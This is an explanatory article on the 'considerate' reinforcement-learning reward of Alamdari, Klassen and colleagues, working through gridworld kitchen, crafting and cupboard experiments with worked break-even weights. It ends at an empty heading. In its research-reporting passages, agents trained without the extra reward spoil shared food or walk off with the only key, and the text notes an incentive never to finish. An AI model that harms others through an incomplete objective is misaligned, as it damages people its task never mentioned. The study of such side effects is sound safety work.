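# What gridworld experiments on considerate reinforcement-learning agents show and fail to show

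## What is a considerate reinforcement-learning agent, and how does its reward work?

A considerate reinforcement-learning agent is a computer program that learns a task by trial and error and earns reward both for its own success and for how well other agents can do afterwards in the same environment. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of reward in *Be Considerate* to keep learning programs from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. They tested it in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds divided into squares. Over several papers, their agents shared a kitchen, built boxes in a factory with only one key, left a doll for the next player, walked past a garden and fetched parcels from a mail room.

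The grids are so small that one can often work out the best behaviour by counting steps. This makes it possible to ask how much of the considerate behaviour the agent learned and how much the experimenters built in beforehand. Answering that requires knowing exactly what the agent is rewarded for.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states. In a gridworld, a state records everything that can change, such as which square the agent stands on, what it carries, and whether a door is open. At each step the agent picks an action, such as moving one square or picking up an object. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In most of these grids every step brings a reward of −1, so the agent collects the most reward by finishing in the fewest steps.

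The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run from start to finish. A discount factor, γ, can reduce the weight of later rewards. Alamdari and colleagues used γ = 1 in all their experiments, so a reward counted the same whenever it came. An episode ends in a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing more.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A value function, V, gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. With a reward of −1 per step and no other rewards, a state ten steps from the exit has a value of −10.

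The agent starts with no information about what its actions do. Q-learning, the algorithm used in all the grids, keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step, the program moves the entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest entry for the new state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes (with probability 0.2 in most of these grids) it takes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives. The grids are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the experimenters could let each new estimate replace the old one. After enough steps the table settles, and choosing the action with the highest entry in each state gives an optimal policy.

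Q-learning finds whatever behaviour collects the most reward. It has no other source of information about what people would like.

### Why an incomplete reward leaves side effects open

Suppose a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. This standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If each step gives a reward of −1, and the straight path takes six steps and the detour takes eight, the returns are −6 and −8. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot takes the straight path and breaks the vase.

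The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but may not be able to list every other possible disruption, such as damage to the electrical sockets or walls. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the others, so an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. Such disruptions are usually called side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the agent's stated reward neither encourages nor penalizes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes a grid built around this problem. It is modeled on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and can easily get one permanently stuck in a corner.

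One general remedy is to penalise change as such. Amodei and colleagues considered a penalty on the distance between the present state and the initial one, but noted that the agent would then resist every change, including those that other agents make. Comparing the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing is better, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot in the middle of carrying a heavy box. They also doubted that change was the real worry, writing, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." People want to prevent harm to somebody's interests.

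The Toronto group started from that remark. In *Be Considerate*, the conference version of the work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) count a side effect as negative when it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of other agents. By this definition, whether leaving a window open is a negative side effect depends on who uses the room next.

### One agent finishes, then the others start

In the main version of the experiments, the acting agent, the only one that learns, first works alone until it reaches a terminal state. Other agents then enter and act in the environment as it left it. They follow fixed policies, so the acting agent can change what they are able to achieve but not how they decide.

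*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot chef in a university dormitory. After the robot cooks and leaves, students come in. They would like a clean kitchen with some milk left in the fridge, and a student with a severe allergy needs the kitchen free of traces of the allergen.

In most of the grids, the researchers first trained the other agents, each on its own task. This training produced both the fixed policies and the value functions used in the acting agent's reward. In the crafting grid, for instance, the other agent trained for 400,000 steps before the acting agent started.

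Alamdari and colleagues treat everyone other than the acting agent as part of the environment. They deliberately avoid multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn side by side and adapt to one another. They argue that a robot cannot compel people to cooperate consistently and rationally, if people cooperate at all. In this setup, the others act only after the acting agent has finished, so they can neither return a favor nor punish the agent for leaving a mess. In the two-stage grids, any step that the agent takes on somebody else's behalf comes from the extra term in its reward.

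In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues concede that agents in the real world do not generally act one after another, each finishing before the next starts. They offer a household robot that works while the residents are out as a case that comes close.

### The reward rule

Write r1 for the acting agent's own task reward. The experimenter also supplies a finite list of possible value functions of the others, together with a probability P(V) for each. This list is the value-function set. When the acting agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, it receives:

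- if s′ is not terminal: α1 · r1(s, a, s′)
- if s′ is terminal: α1 · r1(s, a, s′) + γ · α2 · F(s′)

F(s′) summarizes how well the others can expect to do after the acting agent stops in s′. The auxiliary reward is γ · α2 · F(s′), and the agent receives it once, on the last step. The caring coefficients are α1 and α2. When α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. When α1 = 0, its own task reward has no effect. The formula also allows a negative α2, which Alamdari and colleagues warn could produce an agent that tries to make others worse off.

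During training, the program only looks up numbers in a set of value functions, so the acting agent never watches the others perform. Each value function V can belong to a different person, several can be alternative guesses about the same person, or one can represent the combined return of a group. The next agent does not have to start where the acting agent stopped, because V(s′) can average over a known distribution of starting points.

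Alamdari and colleagues give three definitions of F:

- expected return: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′), summed over the value-function set
- worst case: F(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) above zero
- negative change: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s0)), where s0 is the initial state

When the reward uses the expected return, the acting agent gains from doing favours just as it does from avoiding harm. The worst-case version ignores the probabilities, except to exclude value functions with a probability of zero, so a value function with a probability of 1 per cent can decide the outcome as easily as one with 99 per cent. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this version for avoiding rare disasters.

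The negative-change version compares each value with its value in a reference state, here the initial state. If the acting agent leaves somebody worse off than at the start, its reward falls. If it leaves somebody better off, it gains nothing, because the minimum caps the value at V(s0). As the preprint notes, an agent may still cause some harm and do just enough good to make up for it, because losses and gains within a single value function can cancel out. Using the initial state as the reference would be risky in a world that changes by itself, for the reason Amodei and colleagues gave. This problem does not arise in the two-stage grids, where nothing moves until the acting agent does.

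When the other agents receive a reward of −1 at each step, their values are negative and F is a penalty that the agent receives when it finishes. In some settings, this gives the agent an incentive never to finish.

### A stepladder under four rewards

In an invented example, a robot uses the only stepladder in a shared house to change the light bulbs, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Afterwards, one of two tenants will need the ladder, and the two are equally likely. γ and both caring coefficients are 1. The ladder starts in a cupboard. The upstairs tenant needs 10 steps to fetch it from there and finish, and the downstairs tenant needs 6, so V(s0) is −10 for the upstairs tenant and −6 for the downstairs tenant. The robot can leave the ladder in four places.

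| Where the ladder ends up | Robot's own return | V, upstairs | V, downstairs | Total with expected return | Total with worst case | Total with negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the last bulb | −5 | −20 | −20 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| In the cupboard | −7 | −10 | −6 | −15 | −17 | −15 |
| At the upstairs door | −8 | −2 | −10 | −14 | −18 | −18 |
| On the landing | −9 | −7 | −7 | −16 | −16 | −17.5 |

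Without the auxiliary reward, the robot drops the ladder under the last bulb and scores −5. With the expected-return version, it carries the ladder to the upstairs door, because the upstairs tenant gains 8 steps and the downstairs tenant loses only 4. With the worst-case version, it leaves the ladder on the landing, where neither tenant spends more than 7 steps. With the negative-change version, it returns the ladder to the cupboard. Leaving it at the upstairs door would score −8 − (10 + 10)/2 = −18, because this version would count the downstairs tenant's loss in full and ignore the upstairs tenant's gain.

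The same robot in the same house has four different best endings, depending only on the reward. Both the reward's formula and its weight α2 matter. With the expected return and a free α2, leaving the ladder under the bulb is worth −5 − 20α2, returning it to the cupboard is worth −7 − 8α2, and taking it upstairs is worth −8 − 6α2. The robot therefore leaves the ladder under the bulb when α2 is below 1/6, returns it to the cupboard when α2 is between 1/6 and 1/2, and takes it upstairs when α2 is above 1/2. The landing is never best under this version. The values 1/6 and 1/2 are break-even weights, where the best behaviour switches. Changing α2 between two break-even weights has no effect on what the robot does.

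### Weights for single agents, and skills in place of values

With a single α2 the designer cannot favour one person over another except by adjusting probabilities. A further version of the rule gives every agent i its own caring coefficient αi. Let Ei(s′) be the expected return of agent i, that is, its possible values weighted by their probabilities. On the last step the acting agent receives:

- α1 · r1(s, a, s′) + γ · Σ αi · Ei(s′), summed over all agents

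The acting agent is agent 1, so the sum can also include its own future return, weighted by the same α1 that multiplies its task reward. Suppose both tenants will need the ladder, each has a weight of 1, and the robot will not come back. Then the four endings are worth −45, −23, −20 and −23, in the order of the table, and the upstairs door is again the best place for the ladder. If the downstairs tenant's weight rises to 3, the totals become −85, −35, −40 and −37, and the cupboard becomes the best place.

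Separate weights also allow for notions of fairness. The preprint gives one, which replaces the sum with the lowest αi · Ei(s′), so that only the worst-off agent counts. This differs slightly from the worst-case version of F, which takes the minimum over possible value functions, regardless of which agent they belong to.

All of these rules require somebody to put a number on how well another agent will do. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that asks for less. It uses options, a standard notion in reinforcement learning. An option is a skill with three parts: a set of states from which an agent can start it (the initiation set), a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. The experimenter lists the initiation sets of the others' options and attaches to each the probability that somebody will attempt that option next. On the last step the acting agent receives:

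- α1 · r1(s, a, s′) + γ · α2 · (the total probability of the options that can start in s′)

If all the options are equally likely, the auxiliary reward is proportional to the number of them that the others can still use. The coefficient α2 then limits how many extra steps the robot will take to help them. Suppose α2 = 8 and the robot is about to leave the ladder in a locked room that only one of four tenants can enter. The auxiliary reward there is 8 × 1/4 = 2. In the open hallway it would be 8, so the robot gains by taking up to six extra steps to move the ladder there. The calculation includes whether the tenants can begin an option but not how much effort they then need. A last variant includes that effort again by multiplying each usable option by a value V(s′).

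Only the preprint contains a rule for agents that act at the same time. At every step, the acting agent receives α1 · r1 plus the rewards that the others are likely to be getting at that moment, each multiplied by that agent's weight αi. This rule requires the experimenter to supply the others' reward functions instead of their value functions.

### Where the idea came from

The closest predecessor is the future-task reward from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2020). They reasoned that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and a robot that has broken the vase can no longer put flowers in it. On finishing, the agent therefore receives an extra reward of β · Σ P(i) · Vi(s′), where Vi measures how quickly the agent itself could complete a possible future task i and β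 sets the importance of those tasks. At earlier steps it receives the same amount multiplied by 1 − γ, which is zero at γ = 1. The extra reward then matches the expected-return rule, except that all the value functions belong to the acting agent. The Toronto group used other agents' value functions instead. This matters when abilities differ, because a robot that can open any lock loses nothing by locking a door behind it, while the next person may lose a great deal. The group also used a simplified form of the future-task method as a baseline in its experiments.

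Krakovna and colleagues also found a problem with the plain version of their reward. An agent that values its own future tasks has a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, since some of those tasks might involve the food. They solved this by comparing against a reference state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had followed a default policy such as doing nothing. The negative-change rule uses the simplest form of this method, with the initial state as the reference.

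The considerate version appeared as a preprint in June 2021, with the crafting, garden, doll and mail-room grids. In December 2021, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop paper by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, added the shared kitchen and the comparison with the future-task method. The conference paper followed in May 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. It combines the two-stage experiments and omits the one with simultaneous action. The 2024 note restates the rules for AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, using the garden again as its example.

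### The grids

In every grid, the acting agent's own weight α1 is 1, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. The grids differ in who comes after the acting agent and in which part of the reward the researchers varied.

| Grid | Who comes next | What they need | Rule | What the experimenters varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (four scenarios: salad, peanut, salt, cookies) | One other cook, who has an allergy in the peanut scenario and is shorter than the acting agent in the salt scenario | Ingredients that have not spoiled, a safe kitchen, the salt shaker, or a hot oven | Expected return, α2 = 1 | The type of reward: no auxiliary reward, a future-task baseline, or the considerate rule |
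| Crafting, one after the other | One agent with the same task, making a box | Wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory | Expected return | α2, from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01 |
| Crafting, both at once (preprint only) | Nobody; the second agent works alongside | The same things, at the same time | Others' rewards added at every step | α2, from 0 upwards |
| Doll | Any of six agents, each with its own entrance | The doll, as near to their entrance as possible | All three versions of F, α2 = 10 (5 in the workshop paper) | The version of F, with a future-task baseline and an agent without auxiliary reward for comparison |
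| Garden | Agent 2, who owns the garden, and agent 3 | A short way to the exit; agent 2 also loses 20 if someone walks through the garden | One weight per agent, with α3 = 1 | Agent 2's weight: 0, 1 or 10 |
| Mail room | One of five agents, who can enter different rooms | The mail-room key, in a room that they can enter | Options | α2: 1, 5 or 25 |

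## What did the agents learn to do in the shared kitchen?

In the kitchen grid, a second cook comes in after the acting agent has left. Each collects ingredients from the fridge or the shelves and prepares a meal, and every action gives a reward of −1. Alamdari and colleagues made the acting agent certain about who comes next, so the set of value functions has a single entry with probability 1. The auxiliary reward is therefore α2 times the second cook's expected return.

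They compared three rewards:

- Without an auxiliary reward, only the acting agent's own steps count.
- With the considerate reward, α1 and α2 are both 1, and V is the next cook's value function.
- With the Krakovna-style baseline, the formula and the weights are the same, but V is the acting agent's own value function for the next cook's task. The agent earns reward for how well it could cook the next meal itself.

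The acting agent trained for 200,000 steps in each run, and all the training for the kitchen took about 38 seconds on one workstation.

### Counting extra steps

Alamdari and colleagues report the results as a "step difference". For the acting agent, this is the number of steps its learned policy takes, minus the number it would have taken if it ignored everybody else. For the next cook, it is the number of steps the meal takes after the acting agent has used the kitchen, minus the number it would have taken in the initial kitchen. If a meal would have taken 9 steps and now takes 10, the step difference is 1. A negative number means the acting agent saved the next cook steps, and ∞ means the next cook can no longer make the meal.

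In each cell below, the first number belongs to the acting agent and the second to the next cook.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Krakovna-style baseline | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate reward | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The measure leaves out the length of the meals, so it doesn't show whether one extra step is a large or small share of the work.

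### The four scenarios

In Salad, the acting agent takes its ingredients from the fridge and needs one more step to close it. Without an auxiliary reward, the agent leaves the fridge open, the remaining food spoils, and the next cook has no usable ingredients. With either auxiliary reward, the agent closes it. Both cooks have the same abilities here, so the two auxiliary rewards are the same function and could hardly have produced different behaviour.

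In Peanut, preparing food contaminates the kitchen. The acting agent can clean it in one step, which is enough for an ordinary cook to work there again. But the next cook has an allergy and needs it disinfected, which takes two steps.

| How the acting agent leaves the kitchen | Extra steps | A next cook without an allergy | A next cook with an allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0 | Cannot cook | Cannot cook |
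| Cleaned | 1 | Cooks as normal | Cannot cook |
| Disinfected | 2 | Cooks as normal | Cooks as normal |

The acting agent has no allergy, so the baseline's reward follows the third column. Cleaning is enough there and disinfecting would waste a step, so the agent only cleans, and the allergic cook still can't make the meal. With the considerate reward, the agent disinfects. Raising α2 would not have made the baseline agent disinfect, because the second cleaning step adds nothing to the value that α2 multiplies.

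Salt is a milder version of the same problem. The next cook cannot make the meal unless the acting agent returns the salt shaker to the shelves, which takes one step. The next cook is shorter than the acting agent and needs one more step to get salt from the top shelf. With the considerate reward, the agent put the shaker where the next cook could get it without the extra step. With the baseline, it put the shaker on the top shelf.

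This last result may be partly due to chance. The acting agent spends one extra step whichever shelf it uses, and Alamdari and colleagues write only that it "may" choose the top one if it expects to be the next cook. If both shelves are equally convenient for a tall cook, the baseline has two equally good policies, and the one-step delay depends on which one the program happened to select.

In Cookies, the acting agent does no damage even without an auxiliary reward. It is not using the oven, but the next cook will need it hot, and preheating takes two steps, one to turn it on and one to wait. With either auxiliary reward, the acting agent turns the oven on before it leaves, which takes one step and saves the next cook two. The baseline again does as well as the considerate reward, because the acting agent would need a hot oven just as much if it were baking the cookies itself.

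Agents trained with the considerate reward beat the baseline in the two scenarios where the cooks' abilities differ, and tied with it in the two where they don't.

### What is an impossible meal worth?

Three of the four columns contain ∞, so it matters a lot how the acting agent's reward is defined for a meal that nobody can finish. If a cook loses 1 per step and γ = 1, never finishing gives a return of −∞.

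Alamdari and colleagues use this fact elsewhere in the paper to show that the acting agent won't delay finishing to avoid the final penalty. Suppose that γ = 1, every reward is negative, and at least one policy is certain to finish. A policy that might never finish then has a value of −∞ in some state, while a policy that is certain to finish has a finite value everywhere, so the best policy must be one that finishes.

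The proof only works if the next cook's values are finite, because otherwise finishing could also be worth −∞. They are finite by the paper's definition, under which a value function assigns a real number to every state. The program must therefore have used a finite number for an impossible meal, but neither the workshop paper nor the conference paper reports it.

If the program runs Q-learning in a kitchen where the meal is impossible, the learned values keep falling for as long as training continues, so the final value depends on when training stops. The experimenters can also set a penalty by hand. Alamdari and colleagues do this in their 2021 preprint, in the version of the crafting task where both agents act at the same time. An agent that cannot finish because it never gets the key receives a penalty of 100.

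The choice between −∞ and a penalty of 100 makes no difference to the table, because each scenario has at least one ending that leaves the next cook able to work. It would matter if every way of making the first meal ruined the second, for instance because both needed the last egg. With −∞, every ending would then be as bad as never finishing, so the acting agent would have no reason to finish. With a penalty of 100 and α2 = 1, it would cook and leave despite the penalty.

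### Which results depend on the weight?

Alamdari and colleagues ran the kitchen experiment only with α2 = 1 and did not report break-even weights, but these can be calculated from the step differences. Let D be the number of steps by which an impossible meal counts as worse than a normal one. The acting agent helps when α2 times the next cook's gain is larger than the number of extra steps the agent takes to help.

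| Scenario | Extra steps for the acting agent | Gain for the next cook | Break-even α2 | Break-even α2 if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | D | 1/D | 0.01 |
| Peanut | 2 | D | 2/D | 0.02 |
| Salt, returning the shaker | 1 | D | 1/D | 0.01 |
| Salt, choosing the lower shelf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cookies | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Salad, Peanut and Salt, almost any positive weight gives the same behaviour, and with D = ∞ any positive weight does. An agent with α2 = 0.05 and another with α2 = 50 would leave these kitchens in the same condition. Only Cookies has a break-even weight high enough that a designer might set α2 below it. At α2 = 0.4 the agent would leave the oven off, because turning it on would take a full step for a gain of 0.8.

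This insensitivity comes from how the environment was designed. The ∞ entries mean that the next cook cannot disinfect the kitchen, replace the spoiled food or go and find the salt. In most real kitchens, such problems are easier to fix. If the allergic cook could disinfect the kitchen in two steps, the gain in Peanut would be 2 instead of D, the break-even weight would be 1, and the acting agent in the experiment would have been indifferent between doing the work and leaving it to the next cook. If replacing the salad ingredients took five steps, the break-even weight in Salad would be 0.2. The clean pattern in the table therefore depends on harms that the next cook cannot repair. Such harms exist and are probably the ones that matter most for safety, but they are also the ones for which α2 is easy to set.

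### Is the baseline a fair stand-in for the future-task method?

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline lacks the reference state that Krakovna and colleagues included in their complete method. This omission may be why the baseline lost twice.

Nothing in the kitchen moves by itself, so doing nothing leaves it in its initial state, and the reference state is the kitchen as the acting agent found it. Comparing against that state caps the reward for improvements. In Cookies, the agent would gain nothing by preheating the oven and would leave it off, giving a result of 0, 0. The considerate reward would lose the same two saved steps if it used the negative-change rule. In Salad and Peanut, the cap changes nothing, because the best the agent can do is leave the kitchen as good as it was. In Salt, the baseline would still give the agent no reason to favour the lower shelf. The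 reference state doesn't contain information about the other cook's allergy or height.

Krakovna and colleagues' own experiments gave similar results. They tested their method with and without the reference state in grids containing a vase, a box, or coins among movable boxes. Where they could calculate the auxiliary reward exactly, both versions avoided all side effects. The reference state made a difference only when they tested whether the agent would take food away from people, using a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt. The agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode without the reference state and in none with it.

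The baseline also differs from the original method in ways that are harder to assess. In the original, the agent doesn't know which task comes next, so Krakovna and colleagues spread the probability evenly over all possible goal states and estimate the result from a sample of ten. The kitchen baseline has the next cook's exact task, which is a considerable advantage. But the even spread might have solved Peanut by accident. Some goal states would include a disinfected kitchen, and if the agent had no chance to disinfect it later, leaving it merely clean would make those goals unreachable. With enough weight on future tasks, the agent might then disinfect without any information about allergies. Krakovna and colleagues also choose that weight by trying values from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeping the highest at which the agent still completes its current task, whereas the baseline uses a fixed weight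 of 1. Alamdari and colleagues did not run the original method in the kitchen.

The comparison is a fair test of the one idea the considerate reward adds, because it changes only whose abilities count and holds the formula, the weights and the next task constant. It is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

### Scenarios built to make a point

Alamdari and colleagues say they designed the four scenarios to illustrate properties of their approach. Anyone who knows the rules of each scenario can work out the whole table by counting steps, apart from the possible tie in Salt. The learning algorithm could have failed to find the best policy, but that is unlikely in a small deterministic grid. The experiment confirms that the reward produces the intended behaviour when V is right. It could not have shown what happens when V is wrong, because the researchers obtained V from the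 same policy that the next cook followed. If the acting agent had received the values of a cook without an allergy, it would have behaved exactly like the baseline.

Three members of the group, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, later tried a kitchen where the next person knows less. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022) studies side effects on what people know or believe. The kitchen has two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. After a robot has cooked, a person comes in who did not see what it did and cannot see into closed cupboards. The person wants either the cooking utensils, which started in the corner cupboard, or the dishes, which started in the right-hand one. The robot's reward gives the two wishes equal probability.

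Without an auxiliary reward, the robot puts everything into the corner cupboard because that is quickest, and a person looking for the dishes loses 7. If the robot's reward is calculated as if the person could see everything, the robot puts it all into the right-hand cupboard, and a person looking for the utensils loses 1. With a reward based on what the person can actually see, the robot returns each item to its original place. The robot loses 4 by doing this, and the person loses nothing.

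Here the weight α2 does matter. When the robot moves everything to the corner cupboard, the person loses 3.5 on average, half of 7. If the robot's 4 extra steps are counted relative to that quicker arrangement, it returns the items only when α2 is above 4/3.5, or about 1.14. At the weight used in the first kitchen, it would not return them.

Klassen and colleagues also tested a small mismatch between V and the real person, who checks only one cupboard before giving up. The robot's reward does not account for this. The robot trained without an auxiliary reward now leaves the person unable to finish, an outcome scored as −∞. The considerate robot still does no harm, because either kind of person can easily find items in their usual places. The test was an easy one, since the error in V happened to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

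In two further scenarios, a person can be harmed by a mistaken belief. In one, the robot can take a short path that knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, after which the person slips and loses 10. The robot loses 2 by going around the sign, so its break-even weight is 0.2. In the other, the robot can leave open a cupboard containing expired food, which the person eats, losing 8 (3 for the time and 5 for getting sick). Closing the door takes one step, so the break-even weight is 0.125. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies for these scenarios by hand and computed the values from them, so the robot again learned its own behaviour but not what people would do.

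## What happened when two agents needed the same key in the crafting task?

Alamdari and colleagues kept α2 at 1 in the kitchen experiment but varied it in Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents need the same key, and the acting agent can help the second in several ways, some requiring little effort and others much more.

### The map and the task

Agents in Craft-World use tools, such as axes and hammers, and materials, such as wood and nails, to build boxes or bird houses. The toolshed is in the upper right corner, and there are doors in the upper left and lower right. All building takes place in a locked factory. There is only one key, and an agent can put it down in only two places, near the entrance or near the lower right corner.

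Each agent has to enter through the upper left door, collect wood, a hammer and the key, build a box in the factory and leave. Every step again gives a reward of −1, and no agent can leave without a box. The acting agent goes first.

The acting agent can end its visit in several ways:

- It can walk out with the key, in which case the second agent can never make a box.
- It can leave the key in either of the two places.
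- It can also carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory, so that the second agent only has to fetch the key and go there.

In the 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues add a penalty of 12 for leaving extra wood at the factory, on top of the steps this takes. They don't explain why they chose 12, and they don't mention the penalty in their later papers. But they report the same training time for this experiment in the workshop paper as in the preprint, 9,332.86 seconds, so the later curve almost certainly comes from the same runs and includes the penalty.

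### Raising α2 from 0 to 7

Alamdari and colleagues used the same considerate reward as in the kitchen and trained the acting agent about 700 times, varying α2 from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. For each value of α2, they plotted each agent's return and the average of the two (the preprint shows the sum, which peaks at the same α2).

At α2 = 0, the acting agent leaves with the key. As soon as α2 is above 0, it puts the key down on its way out, which helps the second agent a great deal at little or no loss to itself. As α2 rises further, the acting agent makes larger sacrifices, carrying extra materials to the factory and leaving the key close to the door the second agent will enter through.

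These larger sacrifices lower the two agents' average return. Alamdari and colleagues write in the conference paper, "Too much caring does not yield maximal reward for the collective!" The second agent could have done the same work itself with no more effort.

The switch near 0 also hints at how heavily the acting agent's reward counted a missing key. The lowest positive weight in the sweep was 0.01. If putting the key down took one extra step and the agent already did so at that weight, then 0.01 times the second agent's loss had to exceed 1, so the loss must have counted as more than 100.

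### The cost of each favour

The curve is easier to understand as a list of favours, each with its own break-even weight (the acting agent's loss divided by the second agent's gain). The returns in the next table are invented, but they follow the order of events in the experiment. In the last row, leaving the wood takes the acting agent 2 extra steps and incurs the penalty of 12, but saves the second agent 4 steps.

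| What the acting agent does | Its own return | Second agent's return | Sum | Best when α2 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks out with the key | −24 | −200 | −224 | below 0.006 |
| Leaves the key near the exit | −25 | −34 | −59 | between 0.006 and 1.56 |
| Takes the key back to the entrance | −39 | −25 | −64 | between 1.56 and 3.5 |
| Takes the key back and leaves extra wood | −53 | −21 | −74 | above 3.5 |

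A favour raises the sum when its break-even weight is below 1, because it saves the second agent more than the acting agent gives up, and lowers the sum when the weight is above 1. With α2 at 5, the acting agent gives up 14 to save the second agent 4, because those 4 are worth 20 in its reward.

Whether leaving wood is wasteful depends on the penalty. Without the penalty, leaving wood in the invented example would reduce the acting agent's reward by 2 and increase the other agent's by 4. The break-even weight would then be 0.5, and the sum of their rewards would rise from −59 to −57. The acting agent would leave wood at α2 = 1, and this would be an example of useful rather than excessive consideration.

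Since the acting agent left extra materials at some weight up to 7, the materials must have saved the second agent at least 2 steps. Saving 1 step, even at a weight of 7, would not have offset the penalty of 12. Since the average fell, the steps saved must have been fewer than the acting agent's extra steps and the penalty combined. But they may have exceeded the extra steps alone, in which case the average fell only because of the penalty, whose size the experimenters chose.

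### Both agents in the grid at once

In the preprint's other version of the task, the two agents work at the same time. Alamdari and colleagues used the same map but removed the option of carrying extra wood or an extra hammer, because two agents moving at once considerably increase the number of possible states. Both agents start in the upper left corner, and the key starts in the place near the entrance.

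The second agent follows rules that the experimenters wrote by hand:

- If it has no box and is missing something, it goes for the key if the key is available, then the hammer, then the wood.
- If it has all three, it goes to the factory and makes the box.
- If it has the box and the key, it leaves the key in the place near the lower right corner.
- If it has the box and no key, it leaves the grid.
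- If it has wood and a hammer but the key is gone, it goes to the place near the lower right corner and waits there until the acting agent returns the key.

At each step, the acting agent receives its own reward plus α2 times the second agent's reward. Alamdari and colleagues trained it at three values of α2, and it learned a different policy at each.

| α2 | What the acting agent does | Acting agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
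|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | Uses the key first and leaves with it | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Uses the key first and returns it on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The −123 includes the hand-set penalty of 100 for failing to make a box. The remaining −23 is consistent with the second agent receiving −1 on each of the first 23 steps, then the penalty instead of −1 on step 24, when the acting agent leaves and the episode ends.

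The −33 in the middle row shows that the acting agent's reward has to include steps taken after it has left. When the acting agent uses the key first, it leaves after 25 steps, and the second agent needs another 8. If those 8 steps didn't count, going first would be worth −25 − 25α2 and waiting −33 − 25α2, so the agent would never wait, whatever the weight. The preprint's rule counts them by letting the acting agent collect reward until everybody has finished.

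### Where 1/90 and 1 come from

The preprint states that the two break-even weights were "calculated manually". The calculation needs only the returns in the table. With α1 = 1, the acting agent's total reward under each policy is:

- leaving with the key: −24 − 123α2
- returning the key: −25 − 33α2
- waiting: −33 − 25α2

Returning the key takes the acting agent 1 extra step, and the second agent gains 123 − 33 = 90, so returning it is worthwhile when the weight α2 is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting takes the acting agent another 33 − 25 = 8 steps, and the second agent gains the same amount, so waiting is worthwhile only when α2 is above 1.

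Only the first of these calculations involves the penalty of 100 for failing. If the penalty is P instead, the second agent's return without the key is −(23 + P). The second agent gains 23 + P − 33 = P − 10 when the acting agent returns the key, so the break-even weight is 1/(P − 10).

| Penalty for failing | Second agent's return without the key | Acting agent starts to return the key at α2 = | Acting agent starts to wait at α2 = |
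|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −123 | 1/90 (0.011) | 1 |
| 50 | −73 | 1/40 (0.025) | 1 |
| 20 | −43 | 1/10 (0.1) | 1 |
| 5 | −28 | never | 3 |

An agent with α2 = 0.05 would leave with the key if the penalty were 20 but return it if the penalty were 100, even though the map, the task and the agent's concern for others are the same in both cases.

In the last row, where the penalty is 5, the second agent's return is higher if it fails (−28) than if it waits for the key and then makes its box (−33). A considerate agent would then have no reason to return the key on its way out. At weights below 3, it would take the key and not return it. Above 3, it would let the second agent go first, which takes the considerate agent 9 extra steps and raises the second agent's return by 3. Any penalty below 10 makes failing better than finishing late, so the penalty has to be large enough to reflect that the second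 agent wants its box.

The break-even weight of 1 has a different source, the symmetry between the two agents. They have the same task, the same starting corner and the same reward of −1 per step. Whoever uses the key first needs 25 steps, including one to return it, and whoever uses it next needs 33. If the acting agent waits, the two swap places, so it takes 8 more steps and the second agent takes 8 fewer. The break-even weight would therefore be 1 on any map where the agents are interchangeable in this way. A longer walk to the factory might turn 25 and 33 into 40 and 55, but the ratio would still be 15/15.

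This also explains why the total stays at −58 above α2 = 1, while the average in the sequential experiment falls. The acting agent can't do wasteful favours here, because the experimenters removed the option of carrying extra materials, so a high weight can only change who waits. The worse-off agent's return is −33 under either policy, so a designer who cared only about that agent would have no reason to prefer one.

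Waiting is also safe only because the experimenters' rules require the second agent to always return the key, a considerate behaviour that the acting agent had to learn. If the second agent instead walked out with the key, as the acting agent does at α2 = 0, an acting agent that let it go first could not make its own box.

### Why more weight can never hurt the second agent

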